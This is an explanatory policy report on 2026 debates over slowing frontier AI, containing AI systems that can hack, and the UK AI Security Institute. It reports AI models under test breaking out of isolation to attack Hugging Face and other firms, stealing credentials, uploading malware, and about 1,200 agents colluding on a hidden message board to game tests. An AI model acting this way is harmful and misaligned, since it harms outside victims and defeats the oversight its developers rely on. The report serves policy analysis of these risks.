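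Neither solution works on a company that the authority cannot fine or inspect. If A and B are the United States and China, there is no authority above them, and a government that expects its rival to race has a reason not to enforce its own rules. If its companies are ahead, it can slow them for a while without being overtaken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A country nine months ahead could hold its companies back by up to nine months before a rival caught up. To gain more time, it would have to slow the rival as well, by agreement or through export controls.

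### The signers' different reasons

The signatories agreed on the request but wanted different things from it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants an actual slowdown and describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping, hopes for a future with many superintelligences, and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan.

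They also worried about different dangers. Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, pointed to agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about whether AI would serve the public interest. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, considered American support essential to "the liberties of the free world". A safety researcher at Google DeepMind made an argument about testing similar to Cohen's, that researchers can check whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

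Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". This is probably true of most, but Gao and Carroll show it isn't true of all. Only 76 people left comments, and they may well hold stronger views than the rest. Still, the comments match the statement's request more closely than the 2023 interviews matched the pause letter, since none of the commenters wanted something the statement ruled out.

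### How companies and critics responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The wording resembles the "at some point" that the 2023 pause letter had responded to, but OpenAI now supported preparing for that point.

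Anthropic said that its research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, showed the need for such tools. It had also explained why it would not simply stop. In a passage quoted in Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), it argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing.

The most detailed criticism came from Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wanted a stronger statement. He went through the text clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". According to Soares, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20%, and others at 90% or more. If experts disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising how it could improve commutes. Soares also thought readers would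 take "emerging risks" to mean agents that break out of tests, while many signatories meant AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to keep it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. The wording did bring in the chief scientists, but officials can also read it as a request for slightly better security.

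Another open letter of July 2026, "We Must Act Now", was concerned with the economic effects of AI, which the employees' statement leaves aside.

### Open models and the charge of entrenchment

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about 20 other companies had made a very different request, urging American policymakers to support open-weight models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Global Times, reports their warning that "premature restrictions" could stifle competition or push innovation abroad. OpenAI joined them after a short delay and Anthropic did not sign, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

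The companies' letter served as a counterweight to "Pacing the Frontier" but was not a reply, since it appeared four days earlier. The two requests are partly compatible. OpenAI supported both, and Meta signed the companies' letter while its chief scientist signed the employees' one. A government could pace the newest models and leave older open ones alone. The requests conflict once an open-weight model can automate AI research, because anyone who downloads it can then continue that research at any speed. Pacing would then require limits on which models companies may publish, and the companies argue against broad limits of that kind in their letter.

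Critics of licensing argued in 2023 that large laboratories wanted rules to shut out smaller ones, and the companies' point about competition recalls that charge. Dave Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for restraint, was winning the race. Whether pacing would favour the leaders depends on the rule. Limiting how quickly companies develop the most capable models should weaken the leaders' position by letting others catch up, while expensive audits strengthen it. The July statement does not say which tools governments should choose, so readers cannot tell from it whether the charge is justified.

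### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

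Amodei thought that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that current models provide plenty of material, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to the question of what a slowdown would be for. It also implies that a slowdown would be useful only while models are capable enough to be worth studying but still weak enough to control, and nobody knows how long that will last.

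His plan had three steps:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

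Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the payoff example, this step raises the chance of catching a company that races, even before any fine exists. It also partly addresses a concern raised by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who had told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good start but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". But one company's evaluators cannot verify what its rivals are doing.

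According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceX and Microsoft supported Amodei's essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with it.

### The antitrust suit

That quick agreement led to a lawsuit, described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less, mostly through their leaders' public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

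The payoff table leaves out these customers. In most markets, they get better products at lower prices when rivals cannot agree to hold back, and antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements. Frontier AI is unusual because the race may also harm everyone else. But a court cannot simply take the companies' word for this, since a cartel could use the same excuse.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. The plaintiffs did not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, but their lawyer warned against leaving AI safety to private, self-serving agreements. If their suit succeeds, it would strengthen the case for a public rule, because a company that slows down to comply with the law has not made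 an agreement with its competitors.

By then President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation. Still, Amodei later welcomed two steps by the White House: a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord that recommended embedded evaluators across the industry. The hotline is a small example of the international tools the employees had requested. It lets the two governments share what they know about an incident, but doesn't let them check each other's laboratories.

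### The November essay and the delay

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments before companies train a frontier model or use it internally, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators. Officials could block both training and release. Bengio and colleagues had requested similar powers in *Science* in 2024. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wanted to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

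The most original proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Regulators would find this easier to enforce than a ban on self-improvement, because they would only have to check when a company began using a particular model for research, rather than decide how much help from AI is too much. They would need access to the company's internal records to check this.

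Anthropic voluntarily began following a weaker version, with a 14-day wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

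In the AI Futures Project's model of these measures, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers this estimate slightly too low. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout, these delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

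These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reached a similar result for superintelligence but used the same model, so it is not an independent check. Gould and Bostock explain that a company can keep using its previous AI model during the wait, and that this model is only slightly worse. By these estimates, the speed limit would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

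But the estimates measure only delay. Anthropic postponed the training mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work on these could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time. The postponement also clearly shows the collective-action problem, because six weeks is a substantial sacrifice for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, yet it delays dangerous AI by only a few days.

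Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore stop AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both accept that a country acting alone can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. They disagree about how much time safety research needs, and there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

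### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing "to build it first", of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

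The coalition included Tegmark, Soares and Lessig, who have all supported stronger rules for AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company built around open models. They probably do not mean the same thing by "self-serving regulation". Some may mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, and others may mean rules that would burden its competitors. The statement gives no examples, so the charge is difficult to assess. The law that Amodei outlined twelve days later would bind Anthropic along with its rivals, leave it open to lawsuits and let officials stop its training runs, which a company would not obviously choose for its own benefit.

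The charge about weakened pledges has more support, since the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and three other companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The signatories single out Anthropic because it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

They mainly accuse Anthropic of racing towards something it calls dangerous. As the payoff example shows, racing does not prove that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would behave the same way. It could also call for regulation with little risk to itself while the president opposed it.

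Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that if the company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, recruits and customers will push other companies to copy them. He says this works best for the company in the lead, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that rivals respond to this strategy by competing on capabilities as well as safety, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

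Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence of its intentions than its statements are, so the November delay counts in its favour. But investors did not seem to think it was much of a sacrifice, since the share price rose by about 7% when the market opened that morning. Many things affect a single day's price, but if investors reward caution, Anthropic could afford to wait much longer than 14 days.

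## The October 2026 letter on containing AI systems that can hack

In October 2026, 420 scientists published a letter about containment, or keeping AI systems from reaching outside networks and systems during tests. Several break-ins by AI models under test had come to light that summer. The first was the attack on Hugging Face, one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

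Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and software, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, and the company had removed their usual guardrails for a hacking test. The models also broke into other companies and compromised data belonging to a customer of a separate company. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

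In the spring, a group of OpenAI's models started colluding on how to cheat in tests and set up a secret message board. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief investigation which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked, although early accounts had said they wanted to steal the test answers. OpenAI admitted in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

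OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, starting in April. The models had stolen login credentials and uploaded malware, and one had tried to access money without permission. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator that had left the models with internet access. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and judged that they had recklessly discounted evidence to the contrary. It considered this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it.

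Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026).

The known damage was limited, but how the incidents came to light is worrying. The victim announced the first one before the developer did. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, until a competitor's disclosure prompted the company to look. There may well be other incidents that nobody has looked for.

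### What the scientists asked for

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) appeared on 13 October. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, said the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories came from 34 countries. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had most of the earlier calls, and so did prominent security researchers such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and David Basin of ETH Zurich. Dietterich also signed, although he had complained that surveying people about extinction promotes the idea. The letter concerns break-ins that have already happened, so a person can sign it without holding any view on extinction.

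The letter makes three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of hacking should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems", starting by airgapping the models (disconnecting them from the internet). An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safe ways of giving models more access. Organisations should have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a record of them and eventually make it public.

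In the hospital example, a developer could test its model on a replica of the hospital's network with no connection to anything else. However good the model was at hacking, it could not reach a real hospital. But a model that looks after a working hospital's computers has to download updates and exchange messages, so its developer cannot airgap it. The new body would work out what such a model may safely connect to. The scientists propose the principle that a model's range of actions should depend on how well people can predict what it will do. A poorly understood model might be allowed to read from a short list of approved sites but not to send anything out.

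| Request | Kind of measure | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong containment now, with airgapping as the initial default | Engineering | Organisations "should" adopt it |
| Limits on connected models, matched to how predictable they are | Engineering | A balance that "needs" to be struck |
| More research on AI safety and containment | Engineering | "Needed" |
| An international body for standards and records | Institutional | A recommendation to no named government |
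| Reports of containment failures, public in time | Legal | Incidents "must" be reported |

The letter is milder than the press coverage suggested. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the researchers wanted independent oversight and considered voluntary commitments insufficient, and other headlines called the proposed body a regulator. None of these terms appears in the letter. The body would write standards and keep records, but the scientists do not ask for it to have the power to inspect or fine laboratories. They describe only reporting as compulsory.

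Even so, the letter says developers "must" report, which implies legislation in every country with a developer of such models, because an international body cannot oblige a private company to report anything. The scientists leave it to governments to make the containment standards binding. Legislatures could refer to the standards in statutes, which is how electrical wiring codes, originally engineers' advice, became compulsory. A government could also buy AI only from companies that met the standards, and a court could use them to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

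### Why they want containment and alignment together

The scientists acknowledge that the incidents can be read as evidence that models need better alignment, so that they behave predictably, or as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" by the companies. They don't choose between these readings, and a calculation with hypothetical numbers supports that decision.

Suppose a company carries out 100,000 test runs. The model tries to escape in one run in 1,000, and containment stops 99% of the attempts. That makes 100 attempts, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If better alignment makes attempts ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 10%. Making containment fail a tenth as often has almost the same effect. Doing both cuts the chance to about 1%.

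The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which was not true at OpenAI. Agents that exchange notes can all use a gap that one of them finds, so a single weakness may let hundreds escape at once. Containment therefore has to withstand a large group working together, and a record of stopping individual agents is poor evidence that it can.

The Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security strong enough to contain AI will take years and that AI will improve faster, so there may be many more escapes unless companies slow down. The scientists did not ask for a slowdown. Airgapping partly addresses this concern, because a company can disconnect a test network today without waiting for research. But it makes tests less realistic, as with AISI's tighter internet access, and it doesn't help with the many products that need a connection.

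### What a registry would add

The OECD already keeps a public record of such incidents in its incident monitor. An entry from August, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), covers the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and one at the Chinese company Moonshot. But the monitor works from news articles, so it can only list incidents that a company or a victim has already made public. Anthropic's April break-in, for example, could not have appeared there before the end of July.

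Compulsory reports would fill part of this gap. That summer, one company's disclosure led another to find three break-ins of its own within weeks, and a registry could make such searches routine. An earlier warning might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because Anthropic's models were connected by mistake, whereas OpenAI's escaped on their own. But it would at least have given other developers a reason to check their test systems in the spring.

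The scientists set no deadline for reports and do not define a containment failure, though the registry's usefulness would depend on that definition. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so their secret message board was arguably a containment failure weeks before anything left the company. Requiring developers to report only escapes to the outside world would miss the best early warnings, but requiring them to report every blocked attempt might give officials more reports than they could handle. A company also can't report a failure until somebody there notices it, which took OpenAI's staff weeks.

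### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks before the letter, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four voluntary steps include "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditor's reports.

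The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who signed, said that ways to address the risks were still under discussion.

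The scientists' letter does not mention the accord, though Reuters presented the accord as background to the letter and readers have taken it as the letter's target. The scientists' demand for compulsory reporting still conflicts with the accord's voluntary approach. Under the accord, an auditor reports to the company's own board, but the scientists want failures reported to an outside body and eventually to the public.

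An audit could still help. A competent auditor with access to the test systems might have found OpenAI's message board before the staff did, but California dropped yearly audits from its law. Much depends on who picks and pays the auditor. Gabriel Weil argues, in an article that the Center for AI Safety summarised, that organisations paid by developers to verify their safety have an incentive to grade leniently. He proposes compulsory insurance instead, since an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money.

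The accord also applies only to those who signed it. Moonshot did not sign, and neither did the smaller companies and outside evaluators that test such models. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. If Congress did so, the accord would become the kind of rule that many of the scientists have asked for elsewhere.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that Anthropic also backed, addressed the wider danger. It predicted far more attacks by people using AI, and asked for a surge in the defences of hospitals, water plants and internet infrastructure. This proposal is sensible and resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the scientists began with what developers should do in their own laboratories, where the summer's attacks had started.

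### LeCun's engineering-failure argument

LeCun did not sign the October letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

Considerable evidence supports this. Axios described the developers' mistakes as avoidable. Anthropic's models had an internet connection because of a misunderstanding between two organisations, and the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a real computer after being told it is simulated has done something close to what its testers asked. OpenAI concedes that it was slow to react.

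A faulty test network explains how the models reached other people's computers, but not why hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, or why Anthropic's models carried on despite signs that their targets were real. No outsider would have been harmed if the isolation had held, and the gaps in OpenAI's isolation would also have done no harm if its models had followed their instructions. Both faults were necessary, so calling one the main cause is partly a judgement about which is easier to fix. LeCun may be right on that question, since engineers know how to disconnect a network but do not yet know how to make a model reliably follow instructions.

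Outsiders also lack the evidence to determine how much engineering was to blame. The researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Air accident investigators would not accept such a condition, and US law lets them demand the records.

Even if LeCun is entirely right, governments may still have reason to regulate, because much safety law deals with engineering failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the design. American manufacturers of medical devices must report a malfunction that has hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. California's SB 53 has no such provision for a loss of control, which is why the attack on Hugging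 Face fell below its threshold.

The usual reason for these rules also applies here, which is that a company has a strong incentive to prevent damage to its own property but less incentive to prevent harm to others. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face and others who had no say in how the company ran it. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts similarly conclude that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

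LeCun's argument weakens the case for some of the other calls. If careless test arrangements caused the break-ins, the break-ins are weak evidence for a ban on superintelligence or a halt to training. They would support narrower rules on how companies contain and test models, which is close to what the October letter requests. So his argument is easier to reconcile with the letter than his missing signature suggests.

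The comparison with aviation also has limits. Aircraft standards are based on decades of accident reports, and aircraft inspectors do not face faults that actively evade detection. A model that hacks better than the people who built its test network may find weaknesses that no checklist includes. Regulators can also fail to oversee ordinary engineering, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

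### How governments have responded

The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. But Virkkunen's claim is much weaker for unreleased models, including one of those that attacked Hugging Face, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though lawyers could dispute whether a test that reached the real world by accident counts as such testing.

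MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that an open letter in July had urged the White House to investigate the attack and set up a rules-based process for assessing advanced AI. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the administration announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. Two days before the scientists' letter, the administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models.

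Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills over the summer. Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems. Neither measure would have helped much in July until somebody noticed what was happening, and by then OpenAI's models had been uncontained for days. An early-warning duty would have been at least as useful as a kill switch.

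Canada has come closest to the scientists' proposal. According to Riehl, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" before the letter appeared. The board would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and would include incident reporting. It would do much more than a body that writes standards, so it would be harder to get other countries to join.

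California took the most forceful official action since the letter when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over evidence about how well its safeguards worked, though it comes too late for the victims and may take years to produce a rule that other developers can follow. LeCun's view that the incidents were ordinary engineering failures would help the state, because it is easier to persuade a court that a company should have prevented such a failure than that it should have foreseen something new in its models' behaviour.

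## How much expertise and authority governments have built

A court may eventually decide what OpenAI should have done before July 2026, but that will not help anyone judge the next model. In *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked for regulators that could judge a model early and act on the result, which takes both technical expertise and legal authority. Britain has built considerable expertise and the European Union has passed laws giving regulators authority, but few public bodies, if any, seem strong in both.

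### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as a research organisation inside its science department, after giving £100 million to the task force that preceded it. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records a technical team of more than 30 researchers by May 2024, with leaders recruited from DeepMind and Oxford. By April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also funds work by others, and by February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

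The institute has no legal power over developers, so it can't make them hand over a model, report an incident or postpone a release. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was already concerned in 2024 about reports that the institute had failed to get some models before release, although developers had agreed to pre-release access at the first AI safety summit.

The government later promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to establish the institute in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That law's stated aim was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so it might not have let the institute demand anything. In November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science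 and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### The December 2026 test

The best recent example of the institute's expertise is a test of whether AI models can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that can be attacked without harming anyone. In April 2026, for the first time, a model completed one of the institute's older ranges, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ones. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

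The AI Security Institute published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The figures for time and cost come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
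| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of such a streak, so the true rate is probably higher than that, though the streak does not prove that the model always succeeds. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, which almost any criminal could afford.

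But a criminal could not have bought the model the institute tested. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was sensible for a test of how dangerous the model can be. The setup error is a more serious problem because it makes the result a less reliable measure of how the model would do from outside a network.

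The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's published definition, one of the two ways a model can reach that rating is to devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes fairly close to testing this. It is less informative about the safety of weaker models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt even though it was one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face in July.

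Zero Energy is already much less useful for comparing the strongest models, because two of them solve it every time and differ only in speed and cost. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI released the two Astra models about eleven weeks apart, roughly half the time the institute had needed to build the range. A public tester in this position has to keep preparing several new tests at once.

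### What the institute could do about the result

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model within about a week. The institute could warn OpenAI, brief ministers and publish its findings. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. Neither body had the power to delay the release or require stronger safeguards.

The missing powers may have made little difference in this case. The institute agreed with OpenAI about the danger, and a test without safeguards can't show whether the version customers use is safe. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would have needed a second round of tests with the safeguards on, and details of who would get fuller access.

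The powers would matter much more if OpenAI and the institute disagreed. Suppose OpenAI had rated the model below "Critical" and planned an ordinary release, and the institute had then watched it solve Zero Energy 12 times. The institute could have published its objection, but OpenAI could have ignored it. The Commons committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

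Legal authority would also give testers more time, because a regulator that can refuse permission can make a company wait until testing is finished. An institute that depends on goodwill has to work to the company's launch date. Four days were enough for 12 runs on an existing range, but the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case needed three months to examine one kind of risk.

The committee identified ten gaps in British policy, including access to models, the power to halt them, acceptable levels of risk, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reports, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Nearly all match a measure that Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science*. The committee added stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", which matter most for open-weight models.

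In October the UK government was planning changes to legislation and a new system for responding to AI incidents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 30 November the AI Security Institute published a letter from its two directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham warned a parliamentary committee the same day that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said he wanted a deal among the G20 countries in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The institute believed that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls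 for global action* (2026). Technical staff inside a government can evidently influence its leader by putting their case directly, but only as long as the leader wants to listen.

### The dispute over access to American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it could ask this "because they're American companies". Anthropic seems to have complied, since it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and gave the model only to a group of American organisations.

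The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The public dispute lasted less than three weeks.

It made some sense for the Americans to want to repair government software before more people had a model that could find flaws in it. But AISI is a tester in an allied country, and delaying its access removes a second opinion when it is most useful. For example, its September finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks had qualified OpenAI's own favourable account.

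The reversal also allowed the institute to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra one month later, in December. If the request had still been in force, the institute might have had to wait for the American review or the public release. Although any customer can test a public model, only the developer can switch off a closed model's safeguards.

AISI's expertise therefore depends on the goodwill of the developer and the consent of the developer's government. A British law could remove the need for goodwill, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain, but it would do less about the need for consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A company that received opposite instructions from the British and American governments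 would probably obey the American one, and British customers might lose the product. A threat to close the market would be more convincing if it came from the whole European Union.

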